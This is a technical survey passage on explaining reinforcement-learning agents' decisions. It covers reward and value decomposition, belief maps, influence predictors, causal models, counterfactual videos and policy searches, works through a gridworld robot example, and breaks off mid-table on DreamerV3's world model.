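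A reward with twenty parts produces twenty differences, which is more than most people can take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation, which starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Suppose a delivery robot prefers one route to another, with differences of +5 for time, +4 for safety, +1 for comfort, −6 for battery use and −1 for noise. The disadvantages total 7. Time alone is not enough to outweigh them, but time and safety total 9, so comfort can be left out. The explanation also includes the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every advantage in the set is necessary. Removing either time or safety would leave an advantage of at most 5, which battery use alone exceeds, so noise can be left out too. The resulting explanation is that the robot chose its route for time and safety, despite the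 battery use. At the junction, there is only one advantage and one disadvantage, so the explanation needs both.

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this on Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent has to land a spacecraft. They were surprised to find that shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, governed almost all of the agent's decisions. Even close to the ground, the rewards for approaching the pad and keeping the speed down influenced its decisions far more than the penalty for crashing. In an agent trained with the hybrid architecture, they also noticed large positive values for components that could only be negative, such as the speed penalty. They traced this error, which would not have been visible in the totals, to the optimiser. Both findings came from experts inspecting their own agents, which is the use Juozapaitis and colleagues intended.

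Their method applies to Q-learning. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to a broad class of actor-critic agents by training the critic to estimate a value for each component.

### Values built from predictions

Splitting the value by reward can show only what the designer chose to reward. Suppose a fall carries no penalty and ends the episode, but happens 60% of the time. Going up is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the robot still goes down. The explanation has a single component, the goal, worth 0.2 for going up and 0.25 for going down. It doesn't include the stairs, although they are the reason for the choice.

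Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, let the designer pick any features of the future, rewarded or not. For each feature, the agent learns a generalised value function, which predicts the discounted total of that feature in the way that a Q-value predicts the discounted total of reward. A second network, the combining function C, turns the predictions F₁ to Fₙ into a Q-value:

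Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), …, Fₙ(s, a))

The predictions are called "self-predictions" because they assume that the agent will follow its own policy. They are "embedded" because the agent computes its Q-values only from them, so any preference between two actions must come from a difference in the predictions. If there were a feature for falls, the user would see the 60% risk. But C might give that feature no weight, because in this example the prediction for the goal is enough to determine the value.

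If C is a weighted sum, each feature contributes its weight times the difference between its predictions for the chosen and rejected actions. For other functions, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients. They average the slope of C with respect to each feature along a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's, then multiply that average by the difference in the feature's predictions.

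Suppose C multiplies two predictions. They are 3 and 2 for the chosen action and 1 and 1 for the other, so the Q-values are 6 and 1. The slope with respect to the first prediction equals the second prediction, which averages 1.5 along the line. The first prediction differs by 2 between the actions, so the first feature contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3. By the same reasoning, the second contributes 2 × 1 = 2. The contributions add up to 5, the full difference between the Q-values, which meets Lin and colleagues' condition for calling an explanation sound.

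The method requires redesigning the agent and defining a list of features by hand. Lin and colleagues argue that suitable features already exist in many applications, and the redesign did not reduce performance in their tests. Their agents did as well as standard deep Q-learning in Lunar Lander and in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game against the opponent it had trained with.

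That agent then lost to an unfamiliar opponent, which attacked along the bottom of the map. The agent could afford a defence but bought only one building there. According to the explanation, the damage it expected to do along the top outweighed the benefit of defending the bottom. Lin and colleagues think the agent misjudged the danger because its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack. The split exposed this bad reason, but it could not show how the network arrived at the prediction, because the part that turns the state of the game into predictions is an ordinary neural network.

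*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) uses the weighted-sum version. It computes the value of a footballer's action by weighting predicted tactical features and adding them up. These predictions describe how the players in the data behaved, rather than how a trained agent will behave.

### When the rewards arrive

Even a single component adds up expected rewards from different times. At the robot's discount of 0.5, a value of −0.25 for falling could mean a 25% chance of falling at once or a 50% chance of falling one move later. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) separate such cases by future state, using belief maps learned during training. Others separate them by time.

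*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.26 for the treasure and 3.52 for the coins. Instead of a single Q-value for each action, the paper's network outputs a list of the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps, followed by one number for everything later. The lists are (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for the treasure and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for the coins, so a user can see that the coins arrive sooner. The entries sum to the ordinary Q-value, and Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to produce them with little loss of performance.

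*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits values by both time and kind of reward. Its method can also predict the probability of an event at each step. For the robot, it would give the 25% chance of falling on the first move, which is missing from the Q-value. The program learns its prediction for h steps ahead from its own prediction, made in the next state, for h − 1 steps ahead. This works for a policy that someone else has trained and for actions the policy would not choose, but the program needs experience of the environment to learn from.

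The predictions have to stop at some horizon H. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the part of the Q-value beyond the horizon is at most γ^H / (1 − γ). Keeping that part below 0.1 takes 5 steps at the robot's discount factor of 0.5, but 104 steps at a more usual 0.95.

### Explaining an agent without changing it

Computer network operators may not accept a redesigned agent if it could perform worse. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) therefore leaves the finished policy unchanged and trains a separate neural network to predict the policy's returns from each kind of reward.

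One example is a controller that chooses the quality of the next few seconds of a streamed video. It earns reward for high quality and loses some for changes in quality and for stalling. In two similar situations, it chose medium quality in the first and high quality in the second. LIME, a standard tool that ranks input features by their influence, gave much the same top features for both actions in both situations. The split returns were more informative because they showed an expected stalling penalty for high quality in the first situation and none in the second.

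To train the predictor, Patel and colleagues run the policy in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions. The policy makes every decision in some runs, while in others it takes over after an exploratory first action, which supplies examples of actions it would normally reject. For each run, they add up the discounted rewards of each kind, and the predictor learns to estimate these sums from the starting state and action. For the robot, this would mean placing it at the junction many times, making it go up and recording what followed. About one run in four would end in a fall, and the predictions would settle near −0.25 for falling and 0.375 for the goal. The policy does not need Q-values of its own.

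Patel and colleagues tested the method on the video controller and on one that regulates internet traffic, using recordings not used in training. For both chosen and rejected actions, its predictions were closer to the actual returns than those of two methods that sampled possible futures. Training the controller and the predictor together did not improve the predictor and could make the controller worse. The method requires a simulator, recorded conditions and a reward that divides into meaningful parts. It also suits tasks with some reward at every step. In a game such as chess, where the reward comes at the end, the returns would vary much more from run to run.

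CrystalBox estimates what would actually follow from an action, which can differ from what the agent's own network predicts. The two should be close for a well-trained agent, but they differed for the agent that lost at Tug of War. An accurate forecast of that agent's returns would have predicted its defeat without revealing the false expectation that led to it.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also does without a trained predictor. A user types a question, and a group of language-model agents selects an explanation method and carries it out. To split a Q-value, these agents rewrite the reward function's code to return separate components, then run a simulator forward to record the size and timing of each one. If the user asks what a more cautious controller would have done, the program simulates moving each setting only part of the way towards the value the reinforcement learning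 agent chose.

The language models matched 96.7% of questions to the right method in a test on four connected water tanks. This figure measures the choice of method, not the accuracy of the explanations. The agent was a soft actor-critic, which has a value network, but the split does not use it. The policy network supplies the actions, and the simulator and reward code supply the consequences.

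## The case that training discards the reasons

An ordinary trained agent keeps only the total Q-value, so splitting it into parts takes a redesigned agent, another round of training or a simulator. Alabdulkarim et al. and Yau et al. conclude that explanations require information collected while the agent is still learning.

### One number for many futures

During training, the robot at the junction may fall down the stairs hundreds of times. Once its updates have adjusted Q(up) to account for the falls, it no longer needs the details. Alabdulkarim and colleagues argue that this leaves nothing to explain a trained policy's choices "beyond the fact that some actions have lower expected utility than others". The agents in their own experiments keep even less, because they are actor-critics that learn only state values.

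Suppose a second world has no stairs, and "up" leads instead into a safe, one-way detour that reaches the goal on the fourth move. Q(up) is still 0.125, and Q(down) is still 0.25 because the lower route is unchanged, so a robot trained in either world goes down. In the stairs world, the right answer to "why not up?" is that the robot might fall, while in the detour world it is that the way up is longer. Because the two values are the same in both worlds, a program that reads only those values cannot tell which answer is right.

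Towers and colleagues likewise point out that a Q-value can be calculated from their list of expected rewards, but the list cannot be recovered from the Q-value. The arithmetic is indisputable, but how much it implies depends on what information we want to recover.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues' argument covers two losses. One is the history of training, such as how often the robot fell and when, which nobody can reconstruct without records. The other is the forecast behind the number, meaning what the robot would run into if it climbed the stairs. That forecast depends on the stairs as well as on the robot's past, and the stairs are still there after training.

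### A theorem about intended outcomes

Yau and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. They want to explain an action by its intended outcome, meaning the states and actions the agent expects to follow. According to the theorem, no general method can recover this intended outcome from an ordinary agent after training.

The proof is an example in which an environment has two branches of equal value, so more than one policy is optimal. Two agents can then have the same value estimate even though one is heading for the left branch and the other for the right. A method that uses only this estimate must give both agents the same explanation, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

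The example is sound, but it gives the explainer only one value, while a trained Q-learning agent has a value for every action in every state. Someone with the whole table and the transition model can trace each branch. They take the first action, look up where it leads, find the action with the largest Q-value there, and repeat. This gives the agent's exact path if there are no chance events, or otherwise a tree of possible paths with their probabilities. The table is insufficient only when actions tie exactly, because it does not show which one the agent will pick, but the agent's program must contain some rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first action on the list.

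A conference reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper raised a related objection, that the proof is one counterexample and shows only that an explanation made after training can fail, not that it must. This reading seems correct, because the theorem rules out a method that works for every agent from a value estimate alone but leaves open how many agents are ambiguous in practice. The reviewer added that even the weaker result casts some doubt on explanations of this kind.

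The full table also distinguishes the two junction worlds. In the stairs world, the tile above the junction is the start of the corridor, one move from the goal, and has a value of 1. In the detour world, the tile above is three moves from the goal and has a value of 0.25. A reader can infer part of the reason from these values. If going up always led to the tile above and carried no penalty, Q(up) would be half that tile's value. This holds in the detour world, where Q(up) is 0.125. In the stairs world, Q(up) would be 0.5 but is also 0.125, so something on the first move lowers the robot's return by 0.375 on average.

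The table does not show what causes the 0.375 difference. A 25% chance of falling would explain it exactly, since the robot loses 1 when it falls and also misses the 0.5 it would otherwise have gained (0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375). A penalty of 0.375 for using the route would explain it equally well. Even this inference requires knowing that "up" leads to the tile above, which is already part of the transition model.

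### Finding out afterwards

Anyone with access to the environment can work out expected outcomes after training. Ruggeri and colleagues did this for a version of the Taxi game with traffic and a fuel tank, in which one move in ten fails but still uses fuel. They trained their event predictors on fresh experience after the policy was finished. In one position, the predictions show that the taxi heads straight for its passenger with 10 units of fuel but goes to the gas station first with 9, a plan that can't be read from a single Q-value.

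Because this world is small and its probabilities are known, Ruggeri and colleagues could also calculate the correct answers by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the game. The mean squared error of the predictions was below 0.001 for every event, for both chosen and rejected actions. But individual predictions could be badly wrong. For the chance that the taxi would be moving at a given step after a rejected action, the largest error averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

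Towers and colleagues retrained finished agents by using each one as a teacher for a new network that imitates it. The new network predicts its own future rewards, which should resemble the teacher's only as far as the imitation succeeds.

Ruggeri and colleagues point out that work of this kind needs experience of actions that the trained agent avoids. The trained robot always goes down, so a record of its normal behaviour contains no falls. To learn about the stairs after training, someone has to send it up again many times, which is easy in a simulator but much harder on a real staircase. The robot was already falling during training, so recording those falls would have provided the information without extra trials. This practical argument for keeping records is stronger than the theorem.

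### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues keep their records as belief maps. The belief map H(s, a) has one entry for every state-action pair that might occur in the future. Each entry is the number of times the agent expects to encounter that pair after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced a closely related table, the successor representation, in 1993 for a different purpose.

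The program updates the map whenever the agent updates its Q-values, from the same transition and with the same learning rate:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η × [1(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 in the entry for the present state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a⁺ is again the action with the largest Q-value in the next state. The formula is the Q-learning update with 1(s, a) in place of the reward. For agents that learn from each whole episode after it ends, Yau and colleagues give a version that adds up the discounted visits in that episode.

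They prove by induction that the map and the Q-values always agree, meaning that multiplying each entry of H(s, a) by the reward for that entry's state and action, then summing the results, gives Q(s, a). Both tables start with only zeros, so they agree at the start of training. If they agree before an update, multiplying every term of the map's update by the rewards and summing turns 1(s, a) into the reward r, H(s′, a⁺) into max Q(s′, a′), and H(s, a) into Q(s, a). This gives exactly the Q-learning update, so the tables still agree afterwards. They therefore agree even during training, while the Q-values are still wrong.

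The proof assumes that a given action in a given state always gives the same reward. At the junction, "up" sometimes gives −1 and sometimes 0, so the calculation below uses the average reward, −0.25.

| Move | Reward | Map for "up" | Map for "down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up from the junction | −0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Along the corridor to the goal | 1 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Down from the junction | 0 | 0 | 1 |
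| Onwards from the first lower tile | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Last move of the lower route | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Entries × rewards, added up | | 0.125 | 0.25 |

In the detour world, the map for "up" would have the entries 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for four successive moves, so the maps distinguish the two worlds. In the stairs world, the corridor's entry is 0.375. It would be 0.5 if the robot were sure to arrive there, so the robot expects to miss the corridor one time in four. The fall has no entry because it is described here only as a reward attached to the move. Yau and colleagues dealt with the same problem in blackjack by adding final states for a win, a loss, a draw and a bust. Adding a state for the foot of the stairs would give the fall an entry of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

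Agreement with the Q-values does not show that every entry is correct. The sum multiplies every unrewarded move by zero, so the total would be right whatever the entry for the first lower tile was. That entry is trustworthy because the program computes it from the same transitions as the Q-values, with the same assumptions about the agent's next action.

To answer a "why not?" question, Yau and colleagues subtract one action's map from the other's and display the difference, which reflects timing as well as place. If both routes pass through the same square but one gets there later, discounting makes the two entries unequal, so the square still appears in the picture.

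Deep networks do not guarantee that the Q-values match the map. The networks start from random parameters, so the two do not match initially and the proof by induction has no base case. With tables, this initial mismatch would matter little, because each update replaces part of it with a discounted copy of the next state's mismatch, so it shrinks towards zero. But updating a network for one state changes its outputs for many others, so the changes to the two networks are not guaranteed to match. In Cart Pole, the deep agent's maps were fuzzier than those of an agent that used tables.

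The other obstacle is the size of the maps. The ordinary Taxi game has 500 states and six actions, so it has 3,000 Q-values. Each Q-value needs a map with 3,000 entries, so the maps contain nine million numbers in total. Yau and colleagues consider the method best suited to problems small enough for the Q-values to fit in a table.

### A false expectation in blackjack

Belief maps are most useful when the agent is mistaken. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed replay buffer, a store of past moves that an agent learns from repeatedly. The moves in the buffer were not representative of the game. In the agent's belief map, taking another card on a hand of 15 always led to 20, presumably because every card drawn on a 15 in the buffer was a five.

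Yau and colleagues also ran the trained agent forward in the real game and got the spread of totals expected from a deck of cards. (If a hand of 15 contains no ace, seven of the thirteen card ranks take it over 21.) The simulation correctly shows what would happen, but it doesn't show that the agent's values rest on a run of fives, so anyone who used it to explain the agent's choice would get the reason wrong. CrystalBox has the same limitation.

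The reviewer who questioned the theorem saw this mismatch as the real reason to use belief maps. When an agent's expectations match the world, simulating its behaviour is easy and gives much the same information. But Yau and colleagues had deliberately built the mismatch into the blackjack example, and the reviewer wanted evidence that such mismatches occur in realistic tasks. The reviewer thought they probably do, but one constructed example cannot show how often.

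The example also does not prove that the record has to be a belief map. Someone who still had the buffer could count what followed each card taken on 15, build a transition model from the counts, and find the run of fives. That would give the cause as well as the false expectation, whereas the map shows only the expectation. But large buffers usually keep only recent experience. In Alabdulkarim and colleagues' first experiment, for instance, the agent trained on about 1.2 million frames, while the buffers for its explanation models had room for 50,000. A belief map's averages still include transitions that the buffer has overwritten.

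### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim and colleagues keep a smaller record. They train one influence predictor for each source of reward, such as the goal or the stairs. An influence predictor is a value network that learns beside the agent but takes no part in its decisions. For a source c, it learns

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ × max U_c(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman equation, except that the predictor receives rewards only from its own source and uses their absolute values. A fall counts as +1, so a high value means the stairs are a strong influence. The program has to store separately that the influence is bad.

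The training loop runs as follows:

1. The agent acts in the environment under its own policy, and the program records each transition.
2. For each source of reward, the program copies the transitions into a separate buffer. In the copy, a reward from that source loses its sign, and a reward from any other source becomes 0.
3. Each predictor learns from its own buffer.
4. The agent learns from the original transitions, as it would have done without the predictors.

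When the robot falls, the stairs' buffer therefore receives a 1 and the goal's buffer receives a 0. The agent doesn't use the predictors when it learns, so they cannot make it perform worse, and they work with any learning algorithm as long as someone can observe the transitions. This is their main advantage over the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues, which requires an agent that computes its values in parts.

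The predictors can also differ from the agent in how heavily they discount the future. In the first experiment, a small grid with one goal and some dangerous objects, the agent had a discount factor of 0.99 and its predictors had one of 0.5. An object ten steps further away keeps about 90% of its weight for the agent but only about 0.1% for the predictors. The predictors therefore respond almost entirely to nearby objects, even when distant ones influence the agent's decisions.

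The second experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent had to gather materials and build tools until it could dig up a diamond. The agent had fifteen predictors, which covered achievements such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, forbidden acts such as making a sword, and health. The influence of an achievement rose until the agent completed it and then dropped sharply, so a plot of the predictors over time shows the order in which the agent pursued its subgoals.

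### From two runs to a sentence

An explanation starts when a user proposes an action. The program simulates what the agent will do from now until the end of the episode. Then it goes back, forces the user's action and lets the agent finish from there. For each predictor, it finds the largest influence in every state along a path and averages these figures over the path:

Average influence of c = Σ max U_c(s, a) / number of states

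If the averages for the two paths are similar, the program leaves that source out. If the stairs have more influence on the user's path, it fills in a template. For the junction, the result is something like "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs".

People wrote most of that sentence. The mention of fear is part of the template, and the phrase about the stairs comes from what Alabdulkarim and colleagues call an enhanced reward function, in which a designer attaches a few words to each reward. The predictors determine only whether the sentence mentions the stairs and which route it links them to.

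In Crafter, where episodes are long and many sources have influence, the program uses the proposed action and the five steps after it. It lists every source that has the strongest influence at any of these steps. If the lists for the two paths are the same, it compares averages and lists the top three sources for each path.

Running the two futures requires a simulator, or a world model that predicts the results of actions well enough, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues assume access to one in a footnote. This assumption considerably weakens their opening argument, because someone with such a simulator can count the falls in it, or train the influence predictors after the agent is finished, as Patel and colleagues did for CrystalBox. The training records still save that effort, and they would matter more without a simulator. A program could then compare the influences of the two actions at the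 junction without running either future.

### A predictor that goes looking for the stairs

The maximum in the predictors' equation has an odd effect. Take the predictor for the stairs, with a discount factor of 0.5. Going up brings a 25% chance of a fall, so its fall influence is 0.25. On the first tile of the lower route, the robot can still step back to the junction and go up from there, which gives stepping back an influence of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Carrying on has an influence of 0. The equation takes the larger number, and one step earlier this becomes

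U_fall(down) = 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625

The trained robot never steps back. Once it has gone down, its risk of falling is zero.

The same kind of assumption made the hybrid reward architecture's agent walk into a wall. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars found that an agent that adds up the values of separate learners behaves suboptimally if each learner uses Q-learning on its own rewards, but optimally if each uses Sarsa, which updates from the action the agent actually takes next. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) traced the fault to the maximum in Q-learning's update. Like Juozapaitis and colleagues, they fix it by having every learner evaluate the action the combined agent would choose.

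Influence predictors do not steer the robot, so the fault cannot make it act badly, but it can distort an explanation. Ignoring the sign makes the distortion worse. Because a fall counts as +1, the maximum describes a robot that heads for the stairs at every opportunity, and the predictor's output measures how soon the robot could fall if it tried. If a fall counted as −1, the maximum would at least describe a robot that avoids the stairs.

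At the junction, this is enough to spoil the comparison between the two paths. Suppose the simulated robot goes up and gets through. On the upper route, the largest fall influence is 0.25 at the junction and 0 in the corridor, for an average of 0.125. On the lower route, it is 0.25 at the junction, 0.125 on the first tile and 0 on the next, which also averages 0.125. The program would find no difference and leave out the stairs, the actual reason for the choice. If the simulated robot falls instead, its path is only the junction, so the average is 0.25 and the program would include the stairs. On longer paths, the shared starting point has less weight in the average, so the comparison should be more reliable. In the grid experiment, combining the predictors with their proper signs gave the agent's own action 72% of the time.

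Laroche and colleagues proposed the repair. If the predictor assumes the agent's own next action, and the program averages the influence of the actions on each path instead of the largest influence available, the lower route scores 0 and the upper route 0.125 or more. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' Crafter predictors already come close to this. They learn through proximal policy optimisation, an actor-critic method whose critic estimates the value of the agent's own observed behaviour.

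## The case that explanations need a model of the world

Influence predictors learn during training, but Alabdulkarim and colleagues' program still has to simulate two futures to produce an explanation. Other researchers treat simulation as the core of the task. The answer to "What if the robot had gone up?" depends partly on the stairs and corridors, since the robot's preferences do not determine what happens if it slips on a staircase. On this view, an explainer must be able to work out what would follow from actions the agent did not take, using either a hand-programmed simulator or a transition model learned from experience. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) write that "having just the policy of an agent is not enough to generate explanations", because counterfactuals concern possible worlds that did not happen.

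### Comparing expected consequences

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents an early method of this kind. In its example, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. A user asks why the agent moves up and then right, instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up. The foil is a whole plan rather than one action.

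To simulate the plan, they turn it into a policy by adding a bonus Q_I to the agent's own Q-values Q_t for the actions the user proposed:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The simulated agent then chooses actions as usual, but from Q_f. The bonus should be just large enough for the agent to choose the user's action. It shrinks with the distance d from the real state, in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²), so the agent follows the user's plan at first and gradually returns to its own policy. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer this to forcing the actions because the simulation still reflects how the agent makes decisions, and the agent can still leave the plan if a much better option appears.

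At the junction, the bonus for going up has to exceed 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. But the printed formula bases the bonus on the immediate reward of the user's action minus that of the agent's action, which at the junction is −0.25 − 0 = −0.25. This would discourage the robot from going up, so the formula needs correcting.

The program next runs both policies through the transition model. Trained classifiers translate the simulated states into terms such as "next to the forest", and the actions into outcomes such as "in a trap", which the designer has marked as good or bad. The program then compares the results for the two policies and uses the differences to fill in a sentence template.

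An explanation may leave out the stairs, depending on how it handles chance events. To get a single path from a model with chance events, van der Waa and colleagues follow the most probable transition at each step. Going up succeeds three times in four, so the most probable path contains no fall and reaches the goal one move sooner than the lower route. The robot's choice of the lower route would then look like a mistake. They mention the alternative of keeping all the branches with their probabilities, which would preserve the fall.

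The basic version of the program lists only the consequences that occur under the agent's policy and not under the user's, so it would omit a fall that occurs only on the user's route. A longer version lists the consequences unique to either route and would include the fall.

### A causal graph drawn by hand

A full transition model is hard to learn for a game as complex as StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. Madumal and colleagues therefore model only selected relationships, in what they call an action influence model. A person first draws a graph of which variables influence which others. The graph for a simplified version of the game has nine variables, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and allied units (listed in the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). Each arrow corresponds to one of four actions. For example,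 the numbers of depots and barracks affect the number of allied units only when the agent trains new units.

A person supplies the arrows, and a program estimates the size of each effect. While the agent trains, the program stores the agent's moves and fits a regression equation for each pairing of a variable with an action that affects it. When the agent builds a supply depot, the program updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

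Madumal and colleagues checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action, assuming it would choose whichever action changed its variable the most. With linear regression, the predictions were correct 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot. The robot's actions are continuous, which the method cannot handle accurately.

To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the variables that bring reward, and keeps only the first and last links in the chain. For a "why not?" question, it does this for both actions and reports the differences. In one example, the agent has one supply depot and builds another, and the user asks why it did not build barracks. The program calculates that barracks would be the better choice if the agent had three depots. Its answer is that building a depot is more desirable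 because the agent needs more depots to reach its goal of destroying more units and buildings.

That sentence leaves out the most informative part, the contrast between one depot and three. Barracks also help to destroy units and buildings, so the goal alone does not explain the choice. The state with three depots is in effect a counterfactual state, but the program computes it from the equations and never runs the policy network on it. Instead, the program assumes that the agent sensibly pursues the goals in the graph.

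Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that having to supply the graph in advance is a weakness. They argue that the direction of an influence is much easier to specify by hand than the full dynamics of a game, and that it can be tested against data. Still, a user could learn about the stairs from such a graph only if its designer already knew about them.

In *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021) trained a world model alongside the policy to avoid this dependence on a designer. They used the model to find bottlenecks, the states that are hard to avoid on the way to the goal. For each state on the agent's route, the program simulates a few random actions, lets the policy take over and counts how often the agent passes through the same state again. If it nearly always does, the state is probably a bottleneck. When a user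 proposes a sequence of actions that would fail, the program simulates the sequence and reports the first bottleneck it misses. Sakai and colleagues tested this in a grid maze and did not try to put the explanations into words.

### Showing both outcomes

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show people the two futures on video. Their method, COViz, works as follows in a motorway simulator:

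1. In each state the agent reaches, make it take its second-best action.
2. Let it follow its own policy for another seven steps and record what happens.
3. Reload the simulator at the original state and let the agent continue with its preferred action.
4. Play both recordings together, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have been after the second-best action.

With fewer steps, the actions may not have time to make a visible difference, while with more, the outcome depends increasingly on later decisions. The user could also choose the alternative action, but Amitai and colleagues assume that the second-best action is usually the most relevant one.

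A drive contains too many decisions to show them all, so the program ranks them by

Im(s) = |V(s_p) − V(s_q)|

Here s_p and s_q are the last states in the two recordings. The simulator determines what happens, and the agent's value network determines how much it matters. Amitai and colleagues also tried ranking states by the gap between the Q-values of the two actions, but the paired videos were nearly identical because, in the selected states, the agent had such a strong incentive to stay on its original path that it returned there immediately after the forced action.

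An agent can often undo a single forced action, which Amitai and colleagues describe as a weakness of their method. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. The bonus in van der Waa and colleagues' method has a similar effect because it lasts for several states.

The ranking suits motorway driving, which has no goal to reach. At the junction, both routes would end within seven moves. Both final states would have a value of 0, so the program would rank the decision as unimportant even if the robot had fallen down the stairs.

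A video also shows only one possible future. Three out of four videos of the upper route would show the robot reaching the goal quickly. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) points out that imagining a new future for each action mixes the action's effect with luck. One can answer the forward question by running many simulations and reporting how often each outcome occurs.

### Searching for a better course

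COViz relies on the idea of a second-best action, which means little when actions are continuous quantities such as insulin doses. The second-best dose would be almost the same as the best one. For such tasks, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest change to a recorded sequence of actions that would have led to a better result. If τ is the recorded sequence of states and actions and G(τ) its total reward, they look for an alternative τ′ from the same starting state that minimises

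D(τ, τ′) = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ), subject to G(τ′) > G(τ)

The small number δ prevents division by zero. Each change counts relative to the size of the original action, so raising a dose from 1 unit to 1.5 counts about as much as raising it from 2 to 3.

In the main example, a program sets the insulin dose of a simulated diabetes patient every three minutes and earns reward for keeping blood glucose in a healthy range. One recorded hour earned a total reward of 12.8. An alternative sequence of doses earns 13.7 and is at a distance of 1.13 from the original, an average change of about 6% per dose. It also follows a medical rule to inject 0.03 units whenever glucose falls below 100 mg/dL. The method can enforce such a rule by letting it set the dose whenever it applies, and the search chooses only the other doses.

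Dong and colleagues train a new policy to maximise the average of G(τ′) − λ × D(τ, τ′), where λ sets the weight of the distance, instead of searching through sequences one by one. They adapt TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, and subtract the distance penalty from the final reward of each run. A single policy can then produce alternatives for many recordings.

To evaluate the method, they counted how often at least one of several generated alternatives had a higher total reward than the recording. In Lunar Lander, the success rate was 81%. Setting both engine controls to zero whenever the sideways speed was low reduced it to 31%. But rerunning the agent's original policy from the same starting states, without further training, succeeded 61% of the time. Some of the improvements may therefore come from chance or random variation in the agent's actions rather than from better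 decisions. If we apply their definition to the robot's discounted returns, a lucky trip past the stairs counts as an improvement on the safe route.

Deshmukh, Srivatsan R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, search for a different policy rather than different actions on one occasion. Their method, COUNTERPOL, looks for the smallest change to the agent's policy π₀ that would bring its average return J to a chosen target R. It minimises

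|J(π) − R| + k × KL(π₀ ‖ π)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and k sets its weight. The target can be higher or lower than the agent's current return. For example, one Lunar Lander agent with an average return of 50 started slowly, dropped fast after covering half the distance and landed near the right-hand flag.

| Target return | What the new policy did |
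|---|---|
| 150 | Descended evenly and slowed down for the landing |
| 100 | Descended evenly and landed slightly further left, between the flags |
| 0 | Started very fast, fell freely and landed outside the flags |
| −50 | Landed even further to the right |

A developer can see from such a series which habits reduce the agent's reward. In practice, the KL term kept the policy so close to the original that the target was hard to reach, so Deshmukh and colleagues replace π₀ with the current policy after every few updates. This keeps each stage close to the previous one but does not limit the total distance from the original agent, so the result may not be the smallest change.

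They also prove that if the target is the highest possible return, their procedure is equivalent to trust-region optimisation, a common family of training methods that improve a policy in small steps. In that case, the explanation is the policy the agent would reach with more training.

Both searches suit a doctor or developer who wants a better result. They are less suited to explaining why a competent agent made its choice, because if the agent already acts optimally, there is no better policy to find.

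### An agent that already has a world model

The searches and COViz all use simulators that people programmed, whereas a model-based agent learns its own. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses DreamerV3. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues) reports that DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. Its world model has six parts, and the last column of the table shows what each would contribute if the robot at the junction used a well-trained DreamerV3 and went up.

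| Part | What it does | After the robot goes up |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | Updates a summary of the past, h, from the previous summary, encoded image and action | h reflects that the robot was at the junction and went up |
| Encoder | Compresses the current image into a code, z, with the help of h | A code for whatever the camera now shows |
| Dynamics predictor | Predicts z from h alone, without the image | Stairs 25%, corridor 75% |
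| Decoder | Turns h and z back into an image | A picture of the stairs or of the corridor |
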